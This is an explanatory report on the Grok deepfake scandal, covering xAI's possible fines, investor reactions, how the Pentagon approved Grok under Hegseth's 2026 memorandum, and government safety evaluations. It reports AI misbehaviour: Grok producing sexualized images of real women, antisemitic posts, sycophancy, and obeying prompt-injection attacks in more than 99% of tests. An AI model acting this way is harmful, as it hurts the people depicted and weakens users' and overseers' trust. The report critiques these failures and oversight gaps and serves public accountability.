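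Neither regulator has said which revenue it would use. In Britain, "qualifying" revenue generally means revenue connected with the regulated service, which here is X. That figure would be closer to the one in the first column, and possibly below it, because the AI segment also includes revenue unrelated to X. The base would be larger if Ofcom held other companies in the group jointly liable. EU law refers to the provider's worldwide turnover. The Commission imposed the €120 million fine on X's Irish subsidiary, X, xAI and Musk together, and it could try to include SpaceX in the same way, although SpaceX did not own X when Grok made most of the images.

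The maximum fine is also growing. Fines usually depend on the last full year's revenue, and the AI segment took in about $10.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than three times its revenue for all of 2025. Applying the two maximum rates to that sum gives $1.75 billion. Most of the increase comes from renting out computers, though, and Ofcom would probably have to exclude that rental revenue.

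These sums don't include damages, which have no comparable limit. The plaintiffs in the two proposed class actions want compensation and punitive damages. If courts awarded $1,000 for each of the 1.8 million sexualized images of women in the Times estimate, the total would be $1.8 billion, about the same as the highest possible British fine. Most of the people in the pictures will never sue, and American courts may decide that the users are responsible. Still, the worst outcomes for investors would come from lawsuits and lost markets rather than from fines, which are easier to calculate.

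### Why investors stayed calm

Investors plausibly stayed calm because they expected small penalties. The arithmetic supports this explanation, and in January the main fines were still years away. It is less certain that investors actually reasoned this way, because none has published such a calculation. They would also have needed to be confident that X would keep its users, advertisers and place in the app stores. Events have mostly justified that confidence so far.

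Earlier commitments explain more about the January round, since xAI had sold most of the shares before most of the images existed. That explanation doesn't apply to the investors who bought SpaceX shares in June or lent the company money later that month. They had five months of news and a long list of risks to consider, and they provided more than $110 billion.

Many of those later buyers were probably betting on computing capacity more than on the chatbot. In May, SpaceX agreed to rent computers to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, and on June 5, a week before the offering, it signed a similar contract with Google for $920 million a month from October, according to The Primer Desk. Both companies make rivals to Grok. The Anthropic contract is worth $15 billion a year, almost five times the AI segment's revenue in 2025. SiliconANGLE reported that such contracts provided $1.6 billion of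 the segment's $2.56 billion revenue in the second quarter. Customers who rent a data center have little reason to care what Grok does on X, because a scandal about Grok doesn't make the chips less useful.

This explanation is strong for June but much weaker for January. By January, xAI already had very large data centers and said it would spend much of the new money on more. But the big rental contracts came later, and investors in the round were paying for a company that described itself mainly through Grok and X. The contracts are also less secure than their size suggests, because either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

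Excluding the new rental contracts, second-quarter revenue in the AI segment, which includes X and Grok, also grew roughly 30% from a year earlier, to about $960 million. If the images drove away customers, other growth more than offset the lost revenue.

Ties to Musk clearly mattered for some investors. Tesla and xAI share a chief executive, and Valor leases chips to xAI. Musk's reputation may have had a wider effect in the public offering. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) described the offering as depending on expected growth and "investor servility to Musk" more than on the existing business. This is a journalist's judgment, and faith in Musk is hard to distinguish from faith in his companies' rockets. The bond sale is some evidence that admiration for Musk is not the full explanation, since lenders get no share of the profits if his plans succeed and so have little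 reason to lend at under 6% out of admiration.

Investors may also have weighed the risk from the scandal and decided they could bear it. The S-1 gives this view some support. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, considered it among the most comprehensive inventories of regulatory risk from any large generative AI company. Anyone who had read it and still paid $135 was not deceived about the images. But the S-1 proves only that buyers had the information, not that they used it. The reserve is even weaker support, because probably little or none of it is for the images.

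Different investors probably had different reasons. Most of the January money was already committed, and some of the rest came from investors close to Musk. By June, xAI was a small part of a much larger purchase, and the scandal had barely affected its most promising business.

### Investors who objected or sold

No investor in the Series E round is publicly known to have objected to the images, sold shares because of them or asked for safety terms. Tesla shareholders were suing Musk, but over the founding of a rival AI company. The Series E investors' silence is weak evidence that they approved, since investors in private companies usually complain privately and can't easily sell their shares.

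In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX bought back $2.4 billion of shares from current and former xAI employees as part of the merger. People whose savings are tied up in a private employer often sell when they can, though these sellers may also have had doubts about the company.

Investors who wanted to change Grok would also have had little power to do so. The shares SpaceX offered the public carry one vote each, while shares in Musk's class carry ten and elect a majority of the board. Investors who disliked how Musk ran Grok could not outvote him, but they could stay out of the offering or sell later.

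## How the Pentagon chooses and admits a commercial AI model

The Pentagon had more power than xAI's investors to demand changes to Grok, because a large customer can refuse to buy until a supplier meets its conditions. But in January 2026, the Pentagon's published conditions for commercial AI models mostly protected its own data. On January 9, Hegseth signed a memorandum telling officials to treat several existing checks as obstacles.

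A model reaches the Pentagon's staff in about five steps. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signs an agreement with the company, and security officials authorize the service for a class of network. Someone tests how well the model works, the department puts it on GenAI.mil, and the company keeps updating it. The order can vary. For example, the Pentagon announced xAI's place on the platform before the security approval was complete.

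### The agreements of July 2025

CDAO signed prototype agreements with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as "other transaction agreements", which let the Pentagon buy experimental technology without following most federal purchasing rules. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* puts the value of each at $200 million, but CDAO committed only $1,999,998 at signing, or 1% of the maximum. xAI's name isn't on the list, but the list includes an agreement on identical terms with a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase LLC. That agreement is probably xAI's, since the other two that day went to Anthropic and Google and the Pentagon had announced OpenAI's in June.

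CDAO made the choice under its own purchasing authority and has not explained how it chose. For many other contracts on the same list, the Pentagon said whether it had invited competing offers and how many it received, but it gave no such information for the AI agreements. A former Pentagon contracting official said that xAI's award "came out of nowhere" after other companies had been under consideration for months, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's "Grok"* (2025). Warren, a Democrat, also cited reports that nobody had considered xAI for such work before March 2025, when Musk was working for the government. These accounts suggest a hasty choice, but they don't show that Musk influenced it.

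It is also unclear what CDAO checked before signing. A reporter asked how the office had vetted the four companies' models, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. A defense official replied that the department would assess their risks "as part of" the prototype work and declined to say more. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's earlier AI center, thought the official had missed an opportunity to promise joint testing with the companies. He also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their model weights, the numbers that hold what a model has learned, which would let the government examine the models much more thoroughly. Anthropic said it doesn't share its weights, and xAI did not answer the reporter's questions.

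Signing a deal before assessing the model is defensible for a $2 million prototype, since a prototype is meant to test whether something works. But it is safe only if someone assesses the model before it goes to three million people.

### Security authorization

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's shared computing, sets the rules for outside cloud services. Its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) describes two approvals. First, DISA's authorizing official grants a provisional authorization to a particular service, not to the company as a whole. This authorization usually builds on an assessment by an accredited outside firm under FedRAMP, the government-wide program for approving cloud services. The office that wants to use the service has its own authorizing official, who then considers the risk to that office's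 information and accepts it by issuing an authorization to operate (ATO).

Each approval applies to an "impact level", which depends on how sensitive the information is. Level 2 covers public and other low-risk information. Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, which the law or government policy requires agencies to protect. Level 5 requires stronger protection and also covers unclassified national security systems. Level 6 covers classified information up to Secret. Every tool on GenAI.mil needs Level 5 approval.

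At every level, the examiners assess confidentiality, integrity and availability, which in practice means whether outsiders could read the data, alter it or shut the service down. The requirements include where the provider stores data, how it screens its staff, how it tests its defenses and how quickly it reports an attack. They don't cover how the model will respond when an authorized user asks for something harmful. For example, generating a fake nude image of a stranger on request would not count as a failure under any of the three criteria.

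DISA can revoke an authorization if a service loses its FedRAMP approval or the provider fails to meet its security or contract obligations. The guide calls this "an extreme measure," and DISA promises to work with the provider first. Misconduct involving the consumer version of a product would therefore be grounds for revocation only if it affected security or broke a term of the contract.

The Pentagon has separate guidance on securing AI, dated July 14, 2025, the same day as the xAI award. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) covers threats specific to AI and warns that a model whose data is poorly protected may give biased answers. But it states that it does not set expectations for how AI systems perform, leaving those to CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit and the offices that use each system. It also lets each organization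 decide how much risk to tolerate. This division of labor is normal, since a network security specialist may know little about a chatbot's judgment, but it means that a model can have full security approval without anyone having examined its behavior.

### Test and evaluation

The Pentagon has long experience testing weapons. Developmental testers check whether a system meets its specifications, and an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, judges whether it would work in combat. A general-purpose chatbot fits this process badly because it has no single task. The same model may draft letters and summarize intelligence.

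The Department of Defense had begun to adapt by February 2025, when it published *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems*, a guidebook that treats testing AI as a continuing activity rather than a single examination. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* found that the Pentagon lacked standardized, comprehensive safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses. Staff use desktop chatbots in this open-ended way.

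The department was losing testers at the same time. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had cut the operational test office in half. War on the Rocks, a defense publication, reported that many of its most experienced civilians were leaving. Khlaaf thought the four companies' models would probably fail the usual standards for critical military systems. Those standards would be excessive for the ordinary office work that makes up much of what staff do on GenAI.mil, but Khlaaf responded that small mistakes in routine work can accumulate and end up in military decisions.

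The Pentagon had moved much more slowly a few years earlier. Its Task Force Lima studied generative AI for almost 18 months before endorsing further investment, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

### A place on GenAI.mil

The platform came from the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which was originally set up to run AI pilots and build "sandboxes" for testing on government networks, according to the Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing. By the platform's launch in December 2025, the team belonged to the office of Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Michael complained that the department had "very little to show" for five years of work on AI. He wanted staff to use the new tools for administration, intelligence and warfighting, and planned to bring the models to more highly classified networks later, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial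 AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025).

The launch announcement said the tools were "secure for operational use" because they had Level 5 certification. It mentioned no minimum standard of behavior. On accuracy, the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) cited free training for staff and Gemini's use of Google Search, which it said greatly reduced the risk of invented facts.

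The department advertised Grok's access to live information from X. That feed can be very useful for following a crisis, but it also lets in false or planted material. xAI said the "MechaHitler" posts happened because an update had made Grok susceptible to what X users were writing. Level 5 requirements would help stop Grok from leaking military data to X, but they are not designed for checking whether a post on X is true.

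The Pentagon agreed to put Grok on the platform on December 22, before the scandal. xAI wrote in *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025), published the same day, that it would also supply models for classified work through a separate partnership with the department and "other mission partners". Neither the department's announcement nor xAI's gives a price or the type of contract. xAI described what staff could do "when" its service became generally available at Level 5, so it apparently did not yet have the security approval. The department described Grok as accredited at that level when it gave staff access at the end of August. In January, then, the Pentagon had chosen its supplier but still had at least one formal decision to make, and could have added conditions.

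### Updates

An approved model can change within days. The AI security guide notes that AI systems may change continually and recommends a review at least whenever officials renew an authorization. This review covers the kinds of information the system produces and whether they call for a different impact level. A model could become much more willing to follow harmful instructions without any change in the kinds of information it produces or the impact level they call for.

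Grok published antisemitic posts in July 2025, days after an update. Khlaaf saw this as a security problem because it showed that a company, or an adversary who gained access, could push a model toward a particular view after the government had adopted it.

### What Hegseth changed on January 9

Hegseth signed his memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), on the day xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. Work on it probably began in 2025, since both of its reference numbers end in "25", apparently for the year. It didn't name Grok or any other model, but it affected every step a model has to pass.

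| Step | Who decides | What officials mainly check | What the memorandum changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | CDAO | Usefulness to the military | Makes quick delivery and "objectivity" primary buying criteria |
| Security authorization | DISA, then the office using the service | Protection of data and systems | Lists authorization among the "blockers"; orders offices to accept one another's approvals faster |
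| Test and evaluation | Varies with the system and its use | No common standard for chatbots | Lists testing and certification among the "blockers" |
| GenAI.mil | Michael's office and CDAO | Level 5 approval | Orders leading models for all staff at every classification level |
| Updates | The company and CDAO | Mainly security | Sets a target of 30 days from a model's public release |

Hegseth told CDAO to arrange with suppliers to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. Meeting that deadline was to be "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases, which gives a company that delivers quickly an advantage over one that is slower because it tests more. In an interview with WashingtonExec (2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, called the pace extraordinary for a department that had spent years building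 a testing system.

The memorandum also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board can't suspend the federal law on information security, but DISA's guide and many of the Pentagon's testing rules are department policy, so it can probably waive much of their content. Tillipman noted that Hegseth had not required any replacement for a waived safeguard. A legal commentary, *Governance as a "Blocker"*, argues that this turns oversight from a basic requirement into something officials can negotiate away.

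Michael's office, which was to set up the board, also housed the team that built GenAI.mil. It received monthly reports on how fast the project was moving. CDAO had moved under the office too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* had predicted that this change would create more bureaucracy. A single chain of command makes it easier to settle disputes and hold someone responsible. It also lets officials decide whether to skip a check that would delay their own project.

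*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reports that Congress used the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 to make the Pentagon create a steering committee of senior officials, who will write policy on evaluating AI. The board can't waive that duty, but the committee may not test any particular model.

### The speech at Starbase

Three days later, Hegseth presented the strategy at SpaceX's site in Texas. Before announcing Grok, he recommended that the Pentagon follow Musk's way of running a company, which is to question every requirement, delete the "dumb ones" and go faster. According to the Department of War's transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, he also abolished three innovation councils and told officials who wanted to block progress that they could work somewhere else. An official who asked for another month of testing could easily have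 thought this applied to them.

In the memorandum, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment" there or in the speech, where he repeated the idea. In AI research, the word means getting a system to behave as its makers and users intend, and this is the more likely meaning in a strategy about AI models. But he might have meant agreement among offices, since he had just complained about slow committees when he repeated the idea in the speech. He also did not estimate either risk or say when a model would be too unreliable to use.

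### "Any lawful use" and the new meaning of responsible AI

AI companies usually have policies that forbid certain uses of their models. Hegseth wanted models free of any such policy that might limit lawful military applications. The memorandum gave the department's purchasing chief 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

The argument for this is good. Congress, the courts and elected leaders set the limits on what the American military may do, and a private company has no comparable authority. A commander also can't depend on a tool whose supplier might rule out an operation halfway through. But a company's restriction can be a warning about what its model does badly. If the maker says its model makes too many mistakes to select targets, the law may still allow the military to use it that way. The clause leaves the government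 to discover the problem for itself, which is why the legal commentary describes the clause as moving responsibility for risk from the supplier to the department.

The clause doesn't require xAI to drop safeguards against child sexual abuse material or other illegal images, because making them is not a lawful use.

At Starbase, Hegseth also redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful" AI that the department uses securely and within the law. He said the Pentagon would judge models by whether they were accurate, relevant to the mission and free of ideological constraints on lawful military use. He told CDAO to create benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days, by April 9, and to revise all existing guidance to match. He presented these changes as an end to "equitable AI" and to diversity policies in the department's technology.

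The older definition was broader. In 2020, the Pentagon adopted five principles requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Equitable" meant taking steps to minimize unintended bias. "Governable" meant that people could detect unintended behavior and switch the system off. In October 2024, the Biden administration added a framework for AI in national security that prohibited some uses and required agencies to assess and test AI before high-impact uses. Officials could waive these requirements only for a specific application and with a written justification.

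Truthfulness, security and legality are worth requiring, and truthfulness overlaps with the old principle of reliability. But the new definition no longer covers what happens when a system does something nobody intended, or how quickly someone can stop it.

Even so, Grok might well have passed under the old rules. They mainly concerned how the government used AI, and helping staff write reports would probably not have counted as a high-impact use. But an official in 2024 could have cited department policy when asking xAI why Grok kept making pictures that X prohibited, whereas in January 2026 the same official would have had to explain why the question wasn't a blocker.

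### The case for moving fast

The Pentagon had good reasons to want faster approvals. Commercial AI improves so quickly that a model that takes a year to approve is badly out of date by the time the military can use it. If China's military adopts new models within weeks, American forces that wait may have worse intelligence analysis, slower planning and weaker cyber defenses. Incident reports don't record this kind of harm.

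Slow approval can also be dangerous, though few defenders of the old process mention examples. *Outpaced*, a paper from CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, describes the authorization process as slow, duplicative and often "compliance theater", carried out by people who seldom know both the software and the mission well. It quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because of software problems, while fixes for known faults awaited approval.

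Others besides Hegseth wanted change. The Department of War (2025) announced a new approach to security approval in September, before the memorandum. Congress included a provision to speed up authorizations in the 2026 defense act, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Fostering Innovation & Technology*. In GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*, Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, described replacing periodic reviews with continuous monitoring, which could catch changes that an annual check would miss.

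An official platform may also be safer than unauthorized chatbots. Shanahan was sure in 2025 that people in the Pentagon were already using commercial chatbots without permission. Moving them to a service that protects military data is an improvement even if the models are imperfect.

Competition is another reason to include xAI in particular. Hegseth argued that mergers among defense contractors had left the Pentagon with too few suppliers, high prices and long delays, and he recalled that SpaceX and Palantir, a data analysis company, once had to sue for the chance to compete. With several AI models on one platform, the department can compare them, bargain over prices and switch if one fails or its maker withdraws it. Excluding a supplier over a consumer product would reduce those options, and officials might use that power to punish companies they dislike.

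These arguments are stronger reasons to make checks faster and better than to make fewer of them. CSET considered a proposal to skip assessment before authorization and rejected it, because no financial penalty can undo the damage if an unexamined system exposes sensitive data. It recommended concentrating on the most important security controls, then continuously attacking each system with automated tests. Shanahan had also warned, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, that a race with China could lead the military to field systems that don't work as intended and to discover this in battle. The value of having several suppliers also depends on knowing how each model fails, because otherwise the department can't tell which one to switch to.

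### Would any of the criteria have caught Grok's failure?

Security approval would not have caught the deepfake problem, because Grok's image tool was working as built. The 30-day target measures speed, which made xAI's rapid releases a strength. Hegseth also ordered CDAO to measure how much staff used each AI system and how much it helped their missions, and to base future funding mainly on the results. But usage can be high even during a scandal, as it was in January, when X announced record engagement.

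The objectivity requirement comes closer, since a false picture of a real woman is plainly not truthful. But the memorandum describes objectivity as giving truthful answers to users' requests without ideological "tuning", so a benchmark for it would consist mostly of questions with factual or political answers. Such a benchmark could have caught the "MechaHitler" posts if someone had run it on the updated model, but it would probably have missed Grok's failure to refuse requests to undress people in images. The memorandum treats refusals mainly as a problem, at least when they interfere with lawful military work.

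Legality looks the most promising test because sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere, but the standard Hegseth announced requires the department to use AI within the laws that govern it. It does not cover whether a supplier's other products break the law. Even under a strict legal test, the department would have had no finding about Grok's images to act on, because no authority had yet found that they broke the law when Hegseth spoke. The European Commission had fined X in December, but over its checkmarks and other failings.

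Under ordinary federal purchasing rules, an official must find a company "responsible" before awarding it a contract, a standard that includes a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics. Prototype agreements like those of July 2025 are generally exempt from these rules. An official applying the rules in January would have had to consider whether xAI met this standard, but might still have approved it, since one scandal without a legal finding seldom disqualifies a company.

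The deepfake scandal raised more doubt about xAI's management than about the product the Pentagon was buying. Managers had ignored internal warnings and taken twelve days to impose the first restriction after they began investigating. The product was a separate government version of Grok for work on controlled networks, and a bad image filter on X doesn't show that Grok will summarize a supply report badly.

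The 30-day target leaves the department less time to test each new model, so it must rely more on the supplier's own practices. Waiting a month would have been long enough to learn of the July failure from the news, but not of the image tool's abuse, which became a trend about eight months after the tool could first edit photographs. Deliberate testing would have exposed the problem much sooner, because the tool produced the images in response to plain requests.

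## What was known about Grok's safety, and how objections were answered

Federal agencies tested Grok before and during the scandal, and their findings conflict. One agency judged Grok 4 acceptable in September 2025 but was warning about Grok's safety a few months later. As far as is known, these tests dealt mainly with text, so they are more relevant to what the Pentagon was buying than the altered photographs on X are.

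### Tests by outsiders

xAI gave outsiders little to go on. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, the report in which AI developers customarily describe a new model's safety tests, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported. That doesn't prove that xAI skipped the tests, but customers who wanted to see results at launch had to run their own.

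The security firm SplxAI tested Grok 4 against OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025. Grok 4 scored 0.3% for security and 0.42% for safety, compared with 33% and 18% for GPT-4o, according to CyberScoop. It also obeyed hostile instructions in more than 99% of "prompt injection" attacks, which place such instructions in the text a model reads. SplxAI tested the base models, without the extra instructions an organization would normally add before letting its staff use a chatbot. The scores are a fair measure of how much protection a customer has to add, but they don't reliably predict how a carefully configured Grok would behave.

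Common Sense Media, which rates media and technology for families, assessed the consumer Grok chatbot in 2026. *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) quotes the group's findings that Grok had "minimal content restrictions", held sexually explicit conversations with teenage users and escalated sexually violent language. These findings are about text, but they concern a product for the general public, including children, and adult staff on a military network need different protections.

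Grok looks less exceptional in the most recent test. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. None of their safeguards stopped the investigators from developing detailed plans for terrorist attacks. Dille (2026) reported the finding in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* when GAO released *Artificial Intelligence* in November. The whole industry therefore has trouble refusing dangerous text requests, but the undressing of real people was much more specific to Grok, since rival chatbots refused the same requests.

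### What federal agencies found

In the earliest known federal evaluation, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence and protects government networks, secretly reviewed several language models in November 2024. It found security problems in Grok that it didn't find in Claude and other models, people familiar with the review told The Wall Street Journal (*Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot*, 2026). The findings discouraged some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok.

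The Pentagon's own AI office, CDAO, also declined to pursue Grok while Joe Biden was president. Officials thought xAI made it hard to trace the data behind the model, didn't follow federal standards for responsible AI, and did too little "red teaming", or attacking its own system to find faults. All of this comes only from anonymous sources, and the model the NSA reviewed predates Grok 4 by about eight months. But the objections about record-keeping and testing concerned xAI's practices, which a new model doesn't fix by itself. CDAO signed an agreement with xAI in July 2025, and the Pentagon has not said publicly which of these objections xAI had dealt with by then.

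More is known about the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for much of the federal government. In 2025 it set up a safety team and a procedure for approving "families" of AI models. FedScoop reported that the agency was studying how well models withstand attacks and how readily they spread hate speech. GSA had been expected to reach a deal with xAI that summer, but according to Wired the plan fell through after Grok praised Hitler. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* reported that GSA opened USAi, a platform where federal employees can try AI models, without Grok because the review wasn't finished.

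The safety team then tried to reproduce the July failures in Grok 3 and Grok 4, looked for their cause and tested both models for bias. Based on the results, GSA's data office decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the team's guidelines, an official said in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. On September 25, GSA (2025) announced that it was offering Grok to agencies for 42 cents each. The team's review is the best evidence in Grok's favor, because it looked for the fault that had caused a scandal and the agency still approved the model. But the public has only an unnamed official's summary of the findings.

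By late February 2026, a GSA team had sent senior officials a much more critical report. It found that Grok's failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" and were not confined to unusual cases, according to the Journal. Wilkins's *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk’s Erratic and Sycophantic Grok Being Deployed* cites the Journal's reporting that GSA also considered Grok too eager to please users and too easy to manipulate. Grok was still missing from the USAi platform, largely because of safety concerns, but the site displayed xAI's logo because GSA officials had been told to add it. Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, said the agency evaluates all such models rigorously and had followed its established procedures with xAI.

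Both GSA findings may be right. The 2025 approval came with guidelines that may have limited Grok to certain tasks or required added protections, while the later criticism is about Grok without those guidelines. xAI may also have changed the model in between, or the team may have tested it more thoroughly the second time.

People who had reviewed Grok for the government also told the Journal that it was more susceptible than other models to "data poisoning", in which false or manipulated material corrupts the data a model learns from. This could happen through X, where Musk has asked users to help train Grok and some responded with conspiracy theories, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren. Officials did find Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games, though its tendency to play hostile roles without refusing may also make it hard to keep within limits.

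Some agencies used Grok before they had finished evaluating it. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whose work includes nuclear weapons safety, was piloting Grok to answer questions, summarize material and draft documents. Branch found that the Energy Department's inventory of AI projects still listed the pilot's testing and impact assessment as "in-progress".

Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, led a team that questioned whether Grok met government ethics standards and circulated memos about its safety problems up the chain of command. Johnson resigned in mid-February, partly because he believed safety had become an afterthought, people familiar with the matter told the Journal. When asked for comment, he referred the reporters to a farewell post praising his team for coping with "impossible situations", which is consistent with that account but doesn't confirm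 it.

The memos are more important than the resignation because they show that Pentagon officials had examined Grok's record and objected in writing, so their superiors can't easily say that nobody warned them. *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*, a statement by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, stressed that agencies had raised such concerns before the Pentagon approved Grok for classified use. The dates of Johnson's memos are not public, though, and they may have come after Hegseth's speech in January.

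### Letters from Congress

Groups of House members began pressing both Musk and the Pentagon after the antisemitic posts of July 2025. xAI replied by blaming an "unintended update" to the chatbot's code, according to Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats question Pentagon’s use of Grok AI given record of antisemitism* (2026). xAI also released a new version of Grok in response to their concerns, Wagenheim reported for the news agency JNS.

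In September 2025, Senator Warren sent Hegseth dozens of questions about the xAI contract, including whether officials had discussed it with Musk while he worked for the government and who would be accountable if Grok caused a security failure. DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon’s ‘uniquely troubling’ deal with Musk-owned xAI* quotes a Pentagon spokesperson as saying that the department answers congressional letters "directly to the author". Warren and lawmakers who wrote later may therefore have received replies that neither side published.

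Six Democratic senators, led by Jon Ossoff of Georgia, wrote to Hegseth on February 9, 2026, about his announcement at SpaceX. They cited the fake pornographic images and Grok output that expressed skepticism about the Holocaust, and asked for answers by March 2 (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026).

| What the senators asked | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| Which rules restrict the use of AI in the department, and will it revise them? | Hegseth had ordered a revision on January 9, mainly to speed up adoption and require "objectivity" |
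| Did the department review Grok's earlier failures before the speech? | Johnson's team wrote memos on Grok's safety, but their dates are unknown |
| Did it compare Grok comprehensively with rival models? | The NSA compared several models in 2024; the Pentagon has published no comparison |
| How will it keep Grok from producing racist or sexual content? | No published answer |
| How will it protect service members' data? | GenAI.mil requires security approval for sensitive unclassified data, which Grok had by August |
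| Can X, SpaceX or anyone else see what staff type and what Grok answers? | The contract terms are not public |

SpaceX had bought xAI a week before the senators wrote, and they worried that a defense contractor might gain access to the department's prompts and logs. This concern became more pressing when Grok finally joined GenAI.mil. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) listed the supplier as Starshield AI, named after SpaceX's line of services for governments. The contractor and the AI supplier are now in one group, so only the contract or the technical setup can prevent SpaceX from misusing military data. SpaceX competes with other firms for Pentagon business, and officials may well discuss those firms in their chats with Grok.

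The Pentagon isn't publicly known to have answered the six senators. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, came closest in a statement to the Journal on February 27, three days before the deadline. He said the department was "excited" to have xAI, which he called a "national champion", and looked forward to deploying Grok on GenAI.mil "in the very near future". In the remarks the Journal quoted, he did not address the findings of the NSA, the GSA or the department's own staff.

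Axios reported on February 23, two weeks after the senators' letter, that the Pentagon had reached a deal with xAI to use Grok in classified systems. Warren wrote again on March 15 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). She requested a copy of the new agreement and asked whether the Pentagon had required xAI to fix the problems that the agencies and Johnson had identified. She also asked whether anyone had put Grok through the test and evaluation that military purchases normally undergo.

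Warren brought up an earlier failure that is more relevant to military work than the images are. In 2025, hundreds of thousands of supposedly private Grok conversations turned up in Google's search results. A similar leak from GenAI.mil could expose military plans. But the 2025 leak happened on the consumer service, and the Pentagon's security approval is designed to prevent this kind of failure. Warren set a deadline of March 30, and no reply to this letter is publicly known either. Individual senators can't compel a department to answer their questions.

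### Appeals to the White House budget office

In a first letter in August 2025, Public Citizen and more than 30 other organizations urged the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the rules by which federal agencies buy and use AI, to keep Grok out of federal work. Most of the groups oppose much of what Trump does, Axios (2025) noted, but they relied on his own executive order against "woke AI", which requires the models that agencies buy to be truthful and neutral. They also complained that the government had published no evaluation of Grok, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition Urges OMB to Block Federal Adoption of xAI’s Grok*. In a second letter, Public Citizen (2025) and its allies objected to the 42-cent deal that GSA had since signed.

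The third letter, Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026), is dated February 2 and deals largely with the sexualized images. The coalition argued that OMB's rules oblige agencies to stop using an AI system when they can't adequately reduce a foreseeable risk of severe harm. It demanded that OMB suspend Grok under the GSA deal, investigate how the government approved it, and require disclosure of all the safety tests. An essay on the website of the Yale Journal on Regulation similarly argued that the government was legally obliged to suspend Grok until it had completed a full review.

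The coalition's demand for disclosure is stronger than its demand for suspension. According to Branch, who works for Public Citizen, OMB's testing and termination requirements apply to "high-impact" uses of AI. Helping an official draft a memo probably isn't such a use, and an agency probably doesn't have to drop a text model because the consumer version of the product makes illegal pictures. Suspending the GSA deal would also have left the Pentagon's separate agreement with xAI in place. But the coalition was entitled to ask whether anyone had carried out the required assessments. OMB could have answered in a sentence, and no answer is publicly known.

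OMB issued new purchasing rules on December 11, 2025, between the second and third letters. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) criticized the rules for letting suppliers evaluate their own models and for scrutinizing existing contracts too weakly. Grok was already available under existing contracts. In March 2026, GSA announced a more promising project with the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop better ways of testing models before agencies use them.

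### What a consumer scandal can tell a military buyer

The Pentagon hasn't explained publicly why the images didn't count against Grok, but a defense is easy to construct. The images came from a tool that anonymous strangers could use in public. GenAI.mil's users are identifiable employees whom the department can discipline, and they mostly need help with text. In a sworn statement in June, the head of CDAO, Cameron Stanley, described a separate "Grok Gov Model" with functions tailored to military planning (Fields, 2026, *Pentagon AI chief*). Stanley was helping to defend an xAI data center in court, so he was not a neutral witness to the model's quality, but his statement supports the point that the military was using something different from the chatbot on X.

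Critics reply that the same company makes both the image tool and the product sold to the Pentagon, and that xAI decides how much to test a model before release and how seriously to take warnings. Its record on the image tool was poor, but that is weaker evidence about the company as a whole than it seems. A company can neglect a free feature and still take great care over a contract worth up to $200 million, especially if the customer inspects the work. xAI also changed Grok after lawmakers complained in 2025, and GSA's first tests suggest that the changes were at least adequate.

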